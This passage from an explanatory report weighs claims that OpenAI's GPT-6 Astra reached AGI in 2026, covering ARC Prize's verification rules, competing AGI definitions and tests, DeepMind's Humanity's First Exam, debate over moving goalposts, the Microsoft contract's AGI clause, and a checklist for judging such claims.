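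The offline competition gives the tester the most control, because entrants hand over their code and the private tasks never leave the competition's computers. ARC Prize's 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, so many that some would do well by chance on the tasks behind the running leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2025* explains that the final scores therefore came from a separate set of 120 puzzles. Competitions also need prize money. In 2026, according to Faisal, four teams split a $150,000 bonus for scoring above 85% on ARC-AGI-2.

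Outside teams whose systems need a commercial model or rented computers can ask ARC Prize to verify a result, but they must publish the full solution. ARC Prize reads the code to check that it doesn't record the tasks or contact unknown services, then runs it on the semi-private tasks for up to 12 hours. On ARC-AGI-2, it accepts the semi-private score only if it is within three points of the public score, which would catch a system that had memorised the public puzzles. The code audit can't reveal what a commercial model saw in training.

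The cost of testing the largest models also makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. ARC Prize's policy allows it to accept free computing from the companies it tests if it discloses the gift. To repeat all twelve Astra runs, a second evaluator would need about $360,000 or free computing from OpenAI.

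## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later trace the creation of AGI to about that time, adding, "I think it might be about this model". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

Some of Brockman's other remarks were firmer and some were vaguer. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there" while leaving readers to decide for themselves. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he expected one of three models (the previous one, Astra or the next one) to cross "most people's AGI threshold". Siegler's *OpenAI's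 AGI Eras Tour* reports that Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI.

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived". In the full post, quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, he also wrote that Astra trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more would come online next. Huang had already said in March that AGI was here, but he was answering a specific question from the podcaster Lex Fridman about whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026).

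The AGI Society examined both September claims and noted that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman did cite Astra's ability to use a computer as his reason. He told Stratechery that earlier AI systems needed a specially written connector for each piece of software, whereas a system that can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard can attempt almost anything a person does at a desk.

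That is a good argument for calling a system general, but it doesn't apply only to Astra. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Anyone who calls Astra an AGI because of its general ability has to explain why these Claude models don't qualify.

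### Comparing Astra with seventy-six years of proposed tests

The AGI Society published its comparison a week after the launch. It listed tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's Imitation Game of 1950 and looked for public results from Astra on each, but ran no tests of its own.

The best evidence was for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize had tested Astra independently. For office work, programming, cybersecurity and science, the comparison relied largely on scores that OpenAI reported. For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the only evidence available came from earlier GPT models. The Imitation Game tests whether a machine can converse like a person, and the Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it.

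Several older proposed tests require a physical body or a long trial. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested the Coffee Test, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee. In the Robot Student Test, a machine enrols at a university and earns a degree. OpenAI's launch results include nothing comparable to either test. This counts against Astra only if AGI includes physical skills or long-term learning, and researchers disagree about whether it includes physical skills.

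The AGI Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Around the time of the launch, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

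### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

One of the proposals in the comparison comes from a bet. In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
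3. Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
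9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage regard eight successes as strong evidence of generality. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the fourth task and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof to the tenth, but neither is enough to show that Astra has succeeded at the task. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are much simpler than most commercial video games, and formalising one proof doesn't show that a system can formalise arbitrary proofs.

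The pass mark of eight tasks out of ten is also hard to reach, because three of the tasks require work at the level of a major prize. A system that did the other seven would still fail. Passing would be impressive evidence for AGI, but hardly any well-educated adult could do it, so a system could match most people and still fail.

### How the verdict depends on the definition

The case for Astra is much better than the one in Huang's post. Astra can operate ordinary software, does well in many professional fields, and learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people needed. Brockman argues that it shouldn't matter whether a system remembers by changing its weights or by writing notes, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. He told Stratechery that writing things down had taken AI much further than almost anyone would have expected two years earlier.

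Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies criteria that the consultancy says it published in August 2025, before it could know how Astra would perform. Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. It credits Astra with building tools because Astra wrote its own code libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3. It also credits Astra with learning within a session, though Astra doesn't retain what it learns afterward. It finds collaboration weak because current models don't adapt to someone's preferences over months.

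Forrester was right to publish its criteria first, but its conclusion doesn't follow from its own definition of AGI, which requires a system to act autonomously across domains. Forrester judged that Astra has reached "competent AGI", the first of four stages, but that stage only requires a system to work within a specific domain under close supervision.

Other definitions lead to very different answers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He and Peter Norvig had already argued in 2023 that AGI was here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading.

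| Standard for AGI | Evidence about Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General ability through language (Agüera y Arcas) | Models already had this by 2023 | Met years ago |
| First stage of AGI (Forrester) | Forrester's own assessment | Barely met, in Forrester's view |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Human-level efficiency on one set of games | Not shown |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, without a human comparison | Not shown |
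| Matching a well-educated adult in ten abilities | No launch results for some abilities | Not shown |
| Learning more than people do from less data (Bach) | Training on more than 100,000 processors | Not met |

OpenAI has also described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that this is too vague to measure, because it leaves open which humans the systems are smarter than, at what, and with which tools.

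Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first objection would require AGI to exceed human ability, since a system can match people without doing anything they can't. The second is fair if the definition of AGI includes creativity.

*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) considers six meanings of AGI and concludes that Astra is "proto-AGI". One of the six, the start of a historical period, is closest to Brockman's claim. Bauschard points out that this kind of claim is harder to refute than one about abilities, because if AI transforms the economy over the next decade, people can say the AGI era began with Astra whatever Astra itself could do.

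### Evidence for each of the ten abilities

OpenAI's launch results for Astra include relevant tests for some of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* and none for others, so they aren't enough to calculate an AGI Score.

| Ability | Relevant launch results for Astra | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions | Common sense, history and culture |
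| Reading and writing | Little direct testing | Probably little, since GPT-5 already had full marks |
| Mathematics | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very little, since GPT-5 already had full marks |
| Reasoning | 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and a near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score in one set-up | The framework's picture puzzles and its card-sorting task |
| Working memory | 96.3% on a test of finding details in conversations of up to a million tokens | Remembering sounds and images for a short time |
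| Memory storage | None | Everything a system should retain for days without outside help |
| Memory retrieval | No direct test of the framework's tasks | Producing ideas quickly, and not inventing facts |
| Vision | 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a computer screen | Much of everyday vision, and producing images and video |
| Hearing | None | Speech, voice, rhythm and music |
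| Speed | About 40 minutes for each OSWorld task | Simple timed tasks, compared with people |

Some results can be mistaken for evidence about an ability they don't test. OpenAI's internal hallucination test measures misleading statements about what the model itself can do, while the framework requires a model to invent answers to fewer than 5% of questions about obscure facts. Astra's 4.2% error rate on OpenAI's test therefore doesn't show that it meets the framework's requirement. Similarly, Astra's high score on a set of string quartets is evidence about vision, because the task is to read sheet music from images.

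OpenAI announced an experimental memory feature in Codex that lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier parts of the work for details the notes left out. This may be very useful on a long project, but OpenAI doesn't report how much Astra remembers after a day or a week.

The launch announcement includes no results for memory storage or hearing, so it can't establish whether Astra meets this definition.

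### Humanity's First Exam

A system can have an ability and still use it unreliably. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age in September that he was confident there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. On 24 November, Google DeepMind released a benchmark for finding such things.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 544 elementary questions, chosen to be simple to solve, easy to relate to, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

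The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variations. Rojas reports that 79 of the families use images and 57 use only text. DeepMind published 112 of the questions and kept the other 432 private.

Of the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100% when one success in four was enough for a family, but they averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to succeed all four times. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the top scorer as GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to September's model. The lowest score among the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues highlight was 18.6%.

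Much of the drop for the best models is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will be right four times in a row 89% of the time. Small error rates add up quickly, so the lower figure doesn't mean that these models are easily thrown off by small changes in wording. At 97% per step, an agent that didn't catch and correct its mistakes would have less than an even chance of getting through 23 steps without one.

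Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The largest categories Rojas lists are misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text, probably because a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the wrong facts.

People make careless mistakes too. Someone who got one question in 50 wrong would succeed four times in a row only about 92% of the time, much like GPT-6.2 Astra, so a fair comparison has to score people by the same rule. The exam is a deliberate selection of surprising failures rather than a random sample of everyday questions, so it can't show how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary use. But it shows that a system can solve research-level mathematics problems and still sometimes fail to count mugs, which matters to anyone who defines AGI as having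 no serious gaps.

### Whether the goalposts have moved

Forrester accuses independent researchers of moving the goalposts for AGI towards superintelligence, and singles out Marcus. Hours after Huang's post, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester complains that Marcus helped write the ten-ability definition but then switched to the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage, some of which almost nobody can do.

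The ten tasks are a much harder standard than the definition, and a critic who has endorsed both should say which one decides the matter. But Marcus didn't invent the tasks to exclude Astra, because the bet came almost a year before the definition. Astra hasn't yet been shown to meet the definition either, because the launch results don't test all the abilities it requires.

ARC Prize faces a similar charge because it has replaced each version of its benchmark with a harder one as models improved, and a fourth is on the way. Its defence is that it said in advance what a high score would mean. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it wrote that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". After testing Astra, ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and a step change in what models can do, but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Phan and colleagues gave a similar warning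 about Humanity's Last Exam before any model did well on it.

ARC Prize has a good answer to the charge that it cheated by changing what a pass means. It never promised that passing its test would prove AGI, and it gave Astra credit for passing.

However, if passing a test can't establish AGI and a new test always follows, the series can only show that a system falls short. ARC Prize's approach avoids this problem as long as the series can end. It describes its benchmarks as measuring the gap between current AI and a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person. If its designers searched hard for tasks that people learn easily and machines don't, and repeatedly found none, their failure would be strong evidence of AGI.

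People who claim that AGI has arrived also change their criteria. Huang accepted a $1 billion business as the threshold in March and gave no threshold in September. According to Fox Business, Huang and Nvidia have also defined AGI as passing professional examinations with top scores. TechSpot reported that he called the milestone senseless on an earnings call for the quarter ending in August. Musser notes that researchers used to redraw the line between people and machines after each advance, while AI companies now try to erase it.

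### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For years, a declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, under the resulting clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

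OpenAI's public definition of AGI, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, was too vague for a contract. According to documents reported by The Information, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A profit threshold is easier to check than general intelligence, but it measures something else. A narrow system for choosing advertisements could conceivably make that much money, and a system as capable as a person might make little if competitors charged less for the same thing.

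Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). That month the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI (2025) listed what still depended on AGI:

- Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service would remain the exclusive host of OpenAI's programming interface, until AGI.
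- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on AGI. They would last until 2032 and would include models built after AGI.

In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI removed most of what remained of the AGI clause in their contract. Microsoft announced that its licence would become non-exclusive and that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that this ended the clause. In September, Brockman told reporters that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

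So when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, his statement triggered no payments between the companies, and no panel had to examine the evidence. Under the previous year's terms, the same statement from OpenAI could have started a dispute over billions of dollars. Removing the clause gave OpenAI one less reason to declare AGI early, but it also removed the only formal check on a declaration.

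OpenAI and Nvidia have other financial interests in the claim. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh told Information Age that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Nvidia sells the processors that OpenAI trains on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also said that it is "sort of" here. All this is a reason to want evidence from someone with less to gain, though it doesn't make the claim about Astra false.

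### Questions to ask about any claim of AGI

- Which definition does the claimant use, and who published it before the results were known?
- What result would have shown that the claim was wrong?
- Did one system achieve all the results, or did several systems achieve different ones?
- Which abilities in the definition has nobody tested?
- Which people did the testers compare the system with, and did those people have the same tools and time?
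- How often does the system fail at easy tasks that it can usually do?
- Do older or rival systems meet the same standard?
- Who ran the tests, and what does the claimant gain if people believe the claim?
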